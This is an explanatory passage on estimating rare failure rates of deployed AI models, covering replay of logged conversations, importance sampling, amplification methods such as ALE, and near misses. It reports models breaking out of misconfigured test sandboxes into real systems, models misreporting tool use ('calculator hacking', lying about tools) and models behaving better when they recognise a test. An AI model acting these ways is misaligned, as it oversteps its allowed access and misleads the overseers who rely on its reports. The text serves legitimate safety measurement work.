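If g is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, and the bound is ten times the usual 3/n. A log with no failures gives no estimate of g. Salako and Zhao find situations in which an assessor should be less confident after seeing no failures than after seeing some. This is probably because a few isolated failures are evidence against long runs, which makes the successful uses stronger evidence of reliability.

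### Break-ins with a common cause

The break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests were very few and shared a cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in seven runs, involving four models. All seven runs used misconfigured tests built by the same outside partner, with instructions telling the model it had no internet access. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

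| What the analyst counts | Events | Exposure needed for a rate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that broke into a real system | 7 | Runs with a live internet connection |
| Incidents | 4 | Separate exercises with a live connection |
| Failures to isolate a partner's tests | 1 | Partners or test set-ups that could have had this fault |

Anthropic has published none of these exposures. The 141,006 runs reviewed in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) are only those that might have had a connection. The company later searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and an automated scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. Neither of these later totals is a count of runs with a live connection.

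Dividing all four incidents by the second total gives 0.8 per 100 million transcripts. That is about 2,600 times lower than the earlier figure of 2.1 per 100,000 runs, although the models were no safer. The larger search is still useful because it found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious, which makes it less likely that the count is badly incomplete.

The probability of a break-in is the probability that a test has an open connection multiplied by the probability that the model then misuses it. Anthropic can study the model's behaviour by repeating the situation. In a simulated version of one scenario, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious about how far these results apply outside a simulation. When two runs share a rare condition, the correlation between their failures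 is about equal to the probability that a run fails once the condition occurs. If the 80% figure is right, failures in two runs of Mythos 5 in the same misconfigured test would have a correlation of about 0.8, which is higher than the correlation between Begin and colleagues' betting agents.

Repeating the scenario cannot establish how often tests are misconfigured. Only one such event is known, and a 95% interval based on one event runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 times the estimated rate. Repetition is also of limited use for studying the model. Anthropic says of one experiment that more samples from the same actions would add little precision, because their outcomes are highly correlated.

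### Variation within and between versions

Failure rates can also change while data are being logged. Williams and colleagues compared how much weekly rates of misbehaviour varied within each deployment of OpenAI's GPT-5 models with how much they changed from one deployment to the next. At the median across types of misbehaviour, rates varied more within a deployment than between successive ones. Above the 75th percentile, they varied more between deployments, so the largest changes tended to come with a new model. The researchers excluded GPT-5.4 because the available data covered too little of its deployment.

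The researchers warn that OpenAI updated its system prompts and made other adjustments during these deployments, so some of the variation within a deployment may come from changes to the product. Users may also have asked for different things from week to week. Chance probably contributes too. The sample for GPT-5 contains about 200,000 conversations over nearly 14 weeks, or about 14,000 a week. At GPT-5's average rate of 5.6 unsafe self-harm replies per 100,000, a week's sample would contain 0.8 on average, so the weekly rate would vary widely even if nothing had changed. Chance matters much less for common misbehaviour. GPT-5.2 fabricated facts in 268 replies per 100,000, which is about 70 a week in its sample.

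A change to the system prompt, tools or filters could affect the failure rate as much as a new model, so a version number alone is not enough to define a period with a stable rate. The operator should also log the date of every such change.

### What old failures are worth after an update

The earlier service has a million uses a day, one failure per million uses and an update every 30 days. Its first three versions have produced 90 failures in total. The fourth version has had 5 failures in its first ten days, over 10 million uses.

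The operator could end every record at the update and start a new one. The new records give a rate of 0.5 per million for the current version alone, but they include only 5 of the 95 failures, so the relative standard error is 45%. Pooling all four versions gives 0.95 per million with a relative standard error of 10%, but 90% of the exposure comes from old versions.

A hierarchical model is a compromise between these options. It treats the versions' failure rates as draws from a common distribution and pulls each version's estimate towards the average, with a stronger pull if the versions are similar. Let m be the average rate and s the standard deviation of the true rates between versions, divided by m. If the rates follow a gamma distribution, the estimate for a new version with d failures in T uses is

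(d + 1/s²) / (T + 1/(s²m))

The earlier versions therefore act like 1/s² additional failures.

| Relative variation between versions (s) | Worth of the earlier 90 failures | Estimated rate per million uses | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 0.86 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.64 | 33% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 41% |

If s is 0.5, the old failures count as much as four new ones, and would still do so if there had been 90,000 of them. Four is slightly too high, because the formula treats m as known when it is estimated from only three versions.

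Williams and colleagues report the rates below, per 100,000 replies, for four GPT-5 models. These rates suggest realistic values of s.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | s | 1/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 0.18 | 32 |
| Violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 0.22 | 20 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 | 0.53 | 4 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 1.06 | 1 |

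These values of s are rough, because each comes from only four rates and includes chance variation. For self-harm, chance could explain all of the variation, so pooling the versions seems reasonable. For extremism, the data from earlier versions are worth about one failure, so the operator might as well start the estimate again. An operator should therefore decide whether to pool versions separately for each kind of failure.

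Larger hierarchical models can handle several shared causes at once. Clark, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions*, modelled the censored lifetimes of more than 30,000 graphics processors in the Titan supercomputer. In their model, the logarithm of a processor's lifetime depends on its position in its cabinet and on two random effects for the cabinet. One effect is similar for cabinets that stand close together, because they share the heat of the room. The other is similar for cabinets with close network connections, because they tend to run the same jobs. An AI operator could use one random effect for the customer and another for the version, with similar values for neighbouring releases. But an operator may have only four versions from which to estimate the variation between versions, whereas Titan had 200 cabinets.

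If the failure rate drifts gradually, the operator can instead give recent failures and exposure more weight. With weights that halve every h days and f failures a day, the effective number of failures settles at about 2.9fh. At one failure a day, that is 87 for a 30-day half-life and 20 for a 7-day half-life. But a longer half-life makes the estimate slower to respond. Ten days after an update that halves the failure rate, an estimate with a 30-day half-life reflects about 21% of the change, compared with 63% for a 7-day half-life. Williams and colleagues later thought that recent conversations might have been better for their forecasts, although a longer period covers more kinds of use and is less affected by the season.

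Conservative Bayesian inference is another way to use old evidence. Salako and Zhao describe earlier work by Littlewood and colleagues on replacing an old system with a new one, in which the old system's record counts partly towards the new system if there is evidence that the new one is no worse. The fact that a system is newer is not evidence of this. In the OpenAI data, the rate of disallowed content rose in 14 of 27 comparisons between successive models, though some of the rises are small enough to be chance.

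### When a mixture looks like improvement

As the two-group model of device recalls showed, a fleet can appear to get safer with age even if no system in it improves. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are unsafe and fail at a constant rate of 1 per system-year, the other 900 fail at 0.02 per system-year, and any system that fails leaves service.

| Age in years | Unsafe systems left | Safe systems left | Failures per system-year |
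|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 0.118 |
| 1 | 37 | 882 | 0.059 |
| 3 | 5 | 848 | 0.026 |
| 5 | 1 | 814 | 0.021 |

The hazard falls by more than four-fifths in five years, and it falls to some extent in any mixture of constant rates. If a system's rate is λ, the hazard at age t is the average of λ among the systems that have survived to t:

h(t) = E[λe^(−λt)] / E[e^(−λt)]

Differentiating gives

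h′(t) = −(variance of λ among the survivors)

A variance cannot be negative, so the hazard falls until all the surviving systems have the same failure rate, even if no customer withdraws a risky system.

If the company instead repairs failed systems and returns them to service, the unsafe systems stay in the fleet. The overall failure rate remains at 0.118, and the same systems fail repeatedly. In the first year, φ across systems would be about 1.7. A system that has failed once has an 85% chance of being unsafe, so its expected failure rate is 0.85 per system-year, seven times the fleet average.

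Second failures that come much faster than first ones therefore suggest a mixture, although an incomplete repair could also cause them. The same would be true of the restarted copies in the invented log. Repeat recalls are consistent with a mixture causing the recall hazard to fall, but they don't prove it, because a single issue can create several recall numbers.

An analyst can also mistake improvements to the model for an effect of age. If a company improves its model every month, systems that have been in service for a year run a better version than they did at the start. The hazard then falls with age, even though a system installed today would start at the same low rate. To separate the two effects, the analyst can compare systems of different ages in the same week.

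### Checking the log for dependence

The simplest check is to add up failures and exposure for each week and each version before fitting any model. If one week has 20 failures and the others have about one each, the operator should look for a shared cause. Small counts should be interpreted with care because, with an average of one failure a week, about one week in 50 will have four or more by chance.

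Cluster-robust standard errors allow for dependence within groups without requiring a model of its cause. For a constant rate r, the analyst takes each system's observed failures dᵢ, subtracts the number expected from its exposure Tᵢ, and combines the differences:

standard error of r = √(Σ(dᵢ − rTᵢ)²) / T

where T is the total exposure. If all devices have equal follow-up, this gives the same 22% relative standard error for the recall data. Unlike the earlier calculation, it also works when the systems have different amounts of use.

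For more complicated estimates, such as a Weibull shape parameter, the analyst can instead resample whole systems. The analyst draws 950 devices at random from the 950 in the log, allowing repeats, and keeps every recall of each chosen device. Repeating this thousands of times and recalculating the estimate each time shows how much it varies. Resampling individual recalls would break up the clusters and give an interval that is too narrow.

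Both methods assume that there are many independent groups. If a bad update affects all 1,000 copies, resampling copies will reproduce its effect in every sample, and the interval will not account for the chance of another such update. Resampling weeks would help if an update's effects last only a few days. If they last as long as the version does, the version has to be the group, and four versions are too few for either method to be reliable. With no failures, both methods give a standard error of zero.

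## Adding failures by replaying logs and amplifying rare behaviour

Collecting 50 serious failures from live use can take years, and each one may hurt somebody. A traffic engineer has to rely on live data, because nobody can send the same cars through the same merge again to see whether a queue forms. An AI operator can give a model the same input a thousand times before release, and can alter the model so that it fails more often. Failures produced this way harm no users, but they help estimate the real failure rate only if the operator knows how the artificial rate relates to it.

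### OpenAI's replay method

The method that Williams and colleagues tested at OpenAI has five steps:

1. Sample recent conversations with the current model at random, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Grade the replies for each known kind, and use the share that fail as the forecast.
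5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare the rates.

The team applied this to about 1.3 million conversations and 20 categories of misbehaviour. It fixed its final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release, but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Across three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation overstates how well replay forecasts, because some categories are over a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the replay forecasts and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. Both have a median error of about a factor of 1.5. In the team's planned test, replay did not beat the previous rates overall. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, so it seems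 most useful for warning of changes.

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast. Chance cannot explain the gap, since a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 means about 250 cases in the 700,000 conversations sampled.

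To find the cause, the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. This removes any difference in what users asked, so the remaining error comes from the replay environment. Most of the largest errors came from this environment, and the team suspects the main reason was a sampling pipeline that differed from production. With a perfect copy of the production environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

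Copying the environment is harder for agents, because their tools act on files and websites that have changed since the original session. For its coding agent, the team used a second model to imitate the tools' responses and another to tell real sessions from simulated ones. The other model mistook the simulation for the real session 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitator could consult the original session, the code as it stood then and past tool responses. But simulated sessions that look real can still have the wrong failure rate.

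A model may behave better in a test than in real use if it can recognise the test. Replay has an advantage over written tests here because it uses real conversations, which look less like tests. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of sessions from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

Outsiders can replay public conversations instead. Predictions from WildChat, which was collected in 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from OpenAI's own recent data. In a separate check by OpenAI, 95% of WildChat predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate.

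### Why replay does not reach the rarest failures

Replay produces failures at roughly the same rate as live use, so collecting 50 of them takes about as many replies. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million (the chance is about 10%).

Whether rerunning each conversation 100 times helps depends on how the risk is spread across conversations. If every conversation carries the same tiny risk, rerunning a million conversations 100 times each is as good as sampling 100 million conversations. But if one conversation in 10 million contains a request that always causes the failure, a sample of a million probably doesn't include such a request, and rerunning the sample adds nothing.

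Most methods for amplifying failures estimate how often a model fails on a given prompt when its output is partly random.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often, and then corrects for the alteration. Let p(x) be the probability that the real model gives the answer x, and q(x) the probability that the altered version gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 otherwise. With n answers from the altered version, the estimated failure rate of the real model is

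(1/n) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Each failure therefore counts in proportion to its probability in the real model divided by its probability in the altered one. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* uses the same identity to estimate how often random inputs make a model produce a particular token (a word or part of a word).

Suppose a model can give two dangerous answers to a question.

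| Answer | Real model | Altered version | Weight | Expected number in 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 0.0001 | 100 |
| B | 3 in 100,000 | 20% | 0.00015 | 200 |

The weights of the 300 failures add up to 100 × 0.0001 + 200 × 0.00015 = 0.04. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00004, the correct rate of 4 in 100,000. The relative standard error is about 5%, and direct sampling would need about 10 million answers to match it.

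The method is much less reliable if the altered version rarely produces some of the real failures. Suppose the real model also gives a dangerous answer C 6 times in 100,000, which raises the true failure rate to 10 in 100,000, but the altered version gives C only once in 100,000. In 99% of batches of 1,000, C does not appear and the estimate stays near 4 in 100,000. In the other 1%, C usually appears once, with a weight of 6, and the estimate jumps to about 600 in 100,000. The estimator is unbiased because its average over many batches is correct, but almost every batch gives a wrong estimate. When C is absent, the usual standard error does not reveal the problem.

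Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered models by adding a vector to their internal activations that pushes them towards harmful answers. They could keep the importance weights moderate by mixing in the original model's probabilities or switching back to the original model after the first few tokens. On 313 harmful requests and five small open models, their estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

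The paper's direct counts used 10,000 answers per request, so they cannot confirm rates much lower than 1 in 10,000. One of its estimates is 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check with any feasible count.

Rewording a request can change its failure rate by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the rate of harmful answers from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate in deployment, where users ask for the same thing in many ways. An operator could combine the two approaches by taking prompts from replayed conversations and using importance sampling on each.

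Angell and colleagues also used the rates on 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst rate among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But the random split would usually have put versions of the same request in both groups, which makes the test easier than predicting new kinds of request. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* analyses a related forecast that extrapolates from the highest failure scores in a test set. The forecast is usually too high, but it can be too low if the test set lacks a rare kind of input on which the model often fails.

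### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

A developer that has trained a model to avoid a failure can use the effect of that training to bring the failure back. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) does this with the small model Qwen3-8B. In the paper's main example, the model has to write code that compares two secret passwords, and the time the comparison takes must not reveal anything about them. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test. After further training on secure code, it typically produces no failures in 2,000 attempts.

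The amplification step compares the token probabilities of the model before training, M, and after it, N. It then moves M's probabilities in the opposite direction to the training:

log p_α = log p_M + α × (log p_M − log p_N) + constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, and setting it to 0 gives the model before training. Values above 0 give versions that are less secure than the model before training.

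The locating step sets how far to amplify. The logarithm of the failure rate rises roughly in a straight line with α until failures become so common that the line bends. To find where the straight part ends, the researchers drew 128 answers at each of a range of α values and measured how far the output had moved from M's, which requires no grading. In the example, they chose α = 4.5.

They then drew and graded 1,024 new answers at that setting, of which 124, or 12.1%, were failures. Extrapolating from there requires the slope of the line, s. The token probabilities show how quickly each failed answer becomes more likely as α increases, and the average over the failures gives s. The estimated failure rate at a lower value β is

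P(β) = P(α) × e^(−s(α − β))

Suppose s is 1.5. The trained model is 5.5 steps below the amplified one, so its estimated failure rate is 12.1% × e^(−8.25), or about 3 in 100,000. If the average slope over those steps were actually 1.65, the rate would be 1.4 in 100,000, so a 10% error in the slope changes the estimate by more than a factor of two.

In tests, 37 of 41 ALE estimates were still within a factor of three of direct counts, and the median error was a factor of about 1.4. The lowest rates were about 1 in 100,000, where direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of answers. ALE needed up to about 1,000 graded answers per estimate, plus a few thousand ungraded ones to choose α. All the tests used short pieces of code from one small model and included only cases with at least five failures in the direct count. The results therefore don't show how well ALE works at rates too low to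 count.

Reichherzer and colleagues also applied importance sampling to the same graded answers, and some results resemble the example with answer C. In one task, none of the programs that failed in direct sampling appeared among the amplified failures. Importance sampling's estimate was 1.3% of the true rate, whereas ALE's extrapolation was 31% too high. In another such task, importance sampling's estimate was 11 times too high because one rare failure received most of the weight. Where amplification reproduced at least 90% of the real failures, importance sampling was generally closer to the true rate, and ALE's estimate was once five times too high.

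### Comparing the estimators

Three other methods from 2026 build up rare outcomes gradually. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) used the real model to generate many answers in parallel, pausing at regular checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they copied some of the partial answers that seemed likely to become failures and dropped some of the others, adjusting the weights to keep the total probability the same. The estimated failure rate is correct on average, even if the method is bad at predicting which answers will fail.

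In a test with a tiny story-writing model, about 1.24 in 100,000 stories were toxic. One of the best versions of the method gave an average estimate of 1.29 in 100,000 over 40 runs of 14,336 stories each. But the standard deviation between runs was 2.00 in 100,000, so a single run could easily be wrong by more than the rate itself. Direct sampling with the same number of stories would have a standard deviation of about 2.9, so the method was only about as precise as direct sampling with twice as many stories. The closeness of 1.29 to 1.24 also means little, because the 1.24 figure comes from just 13 toxic stories in about a million.

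Angell and colleagues' method had a standard deviation of 3.7 in this test, worse than direct sampling. Its efficiency evidently depends on how well the altered version suits the task.

The weighted method lets the operator reuse the answers if the definition of failure changes. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold in another test, making failures over six times as common, their reused samples gave estimates within 15% of the direct count. Two methods that had concentrated on the original failures gave estimates about 60% too low.

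In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) started with a finished text, cut it at a random point and had the model rewrite the rest. They kept or rejected the new version by a rule that favours rare outcomes, and corrected for that bias afterwards. They used this method to estimate how often a model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read.

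*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) divides a rare event into levels and multiplies the probabilities of getting from each level to the next. If one case in ten advances at each of six levels, the event has a probability of one in a million. The paper tests rates down to one in a billion, but only in models with one to four layers, and the event is only that a chosen token becomes the model's most likely output. Methods that searched for suitable inputs often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, and another method tended to give estimates that were too high.

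| Method | Access needed | Rates tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay (Williams and colleagues) | Past conversations and the new model | About 1 in a million to 3 in 1,000 | Median error for GPT-5.4 a factor of 1.5, worst 21 |
| Steered importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights | Checked to about 1 in 10,000 | Equal to 10 to 20 times as many direct samples, but worse than direct sampling in Liu's test |
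| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Token probabilities from two versions | About 1 in 100,000 and above | 37 of 41 within a factor of three |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Internal activations and a failure score | About 1 in 100,000 and above | Standard deviation of one run about 160% of the rate |
| Rewriting from a random point (Dorman and colleagues) | Completions and a smoothly varying score | Well below 1 in 4 million | Probably the right order of magnitude |
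| Multilevel splitting (Parulekar and Liu) | Internal activations | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion | Centred near the true rates, but with some large underestimates |

The methods that estimated the lowest rates did so for very simple events in tiny models. For a developer with both versions of a model, ALE has the most convincing evidence at rates near 1 in 100,000. A company that rents a model usually can't access its weights or full token probabilities, but it can replay its own logs if its contract and privacy rules allow it.

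### Accelerated testing

Engineers who cannot wait years for a component to fail often use accelerated life testing. They run the component at a high temperature, measure its failure rate, and divide that rate by an acceleration factor to get the rate in normal use. The factor comes from a formula that relates temperature to lifetime. ALE works similarly. With a slope of 1.5, its acceleration factor from the trained model to the amplified one is e^8.25, or about 3,800. Traffic engineers also extrapolate this way when they fit a curve to breakdowns in heavy traffic to estimate the risk at lighter flows.

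Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, applied the idea by giving models the same prompts repeatedly at different temperatures, the setting that controls randomness. Models with similar scores after a few samples could have quite different failure rates after many. Broadwater used the highest temperature, 1.0, only for calibration and did not treat it as typical of real use.

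There is no established formula for converting a language model's failure rate at one sampling temperature into its rate at another. Stress can also cause kinds of failure that wouldn't occur in normal use. Solder that melts in an overheated circuit board doesn't help an engineer predict failures at room temperature. In the same way, a high sampling temperature may produce gibberish that users would never see, and Broadwater counted gibberish as a failure. Stress tests are good for finding weaknesses and comparing versions, but an operator would need to measure how failure rates under stress relate to those in deployment before using the results to estimate a deployment rate.

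### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have led to harm but did not, such as when a permission check stops an agent from deleting a customer's files. If near misses and harmful cases are counted together, the rate of harm is the rate of these events multiplied by the share that end in harm.

It might seem that common near misses must make the estimate more precise. Suppose a log of 10 million uses has 400 near misses, of which 4 ended in harm. The product is

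400/10,000,000 × 4/400 = 4/10,000,000

The number of near misses cancels. The result is the ordinary estimate from four failures, with a relative standard error of 50%.

Near misses help only if the operator has other evidence about the share that end in harm. If earlier versions had 5,000 near misses and 50 ended in harm, the share is 1%. Applied to the current version's 400 near misses, this again gives 4 expected failures, but with a relative standard error of about 15%. The estimate assumes that the update did not change the share. Such a share can change, since Waymo's injury crashes are less often serious than those of human drivers.

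An AI operator can also measure the share directly by restarting the system from each near miss in a sealed copy of its environment. If the permission check fails once in 100 attempts, for instance, the operator can run the agent with the check disabled to see what it would have deleted. Parulekar and Liu's levels use the same principle, since each level is a near miss for the next.

### Checking the link with a few real failures

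All these estimates depend on how failures in an artificial setting relate to failures in real use. Replay assumes a faithful environment and requests similar to real ones, ALE assumes a straight-line relationship, and importance sampling needs an altered version of the model that produces the real model's failures. Collecting more artificial failures makes the estimate more precise but does not correct errors in these assumptions.

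A few real failures can reveal a large forecasting error. At the forecast rate of calculator hacking, GPT-5.4's first 20,000 replies would contain about 0.3 cases on average, compared with about seven at the actual rate. If the forecast had been right, the chance of three or more cases would have been 0.5%.

Small forecast errors are harder to detect. If a forecast predicts 2 failures and 5 occur, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.8 to 5.8 times the forecast, so the forecast could be right or far too low. The evidence is even weaker if the real failures share a cause.

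The accuracy of past forecasts indicates how much weight a new one deserves. In the hierarchical model for successive versions, earlier data with a relative error of s counted as much as 1/s² failures. By the same rule, replay's typical error for GPT-5.4 makes a forecast count as much as about one real failure if calculator hacking is included and about three if it is not. Even a modest number of real failures should therefore outweigh the forecast.

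The forecast and the observed failures should also be tested for a contradiction before they are combined. If the forecast for calculator hacking were given the weight of two observed failures, combining it with the seven real cases in 20,000 replies would give an estimate of 6.5 per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, and the seven cases alone would have given 35.

For importance sampling and ALE, the operator can check whether each real failure resembles an amplified one. If ten out of ten independent failures do, amplification probably reproduces at least 74% of real failures (95% lower bound). An operator with access to token probabilities can also calculate the weight, p/q, for the text of each real failure. In the earlier example, answer C had a weight of 6, while A and B had weights below 0.001. The operator would have learned from a single recorded case of C that the altered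 version was unsuitable.

Before releasing a new model, the operator can check the replay method by replaying the current model on its own conversations and comparing the resulting rate with the one already in the log. A large difference points to a fault in the replay environment, which the operator can fix before forecasting the next version's rate.

A log with no real failures is a weak check on an amplification method's estimate. Suppose the method estimates one failure in 10 million uses, and the log has a million uses without a failure. The log is consistent with the estimate, but by the 3/T rule it is also consistent with a failure rate 30 times as high.
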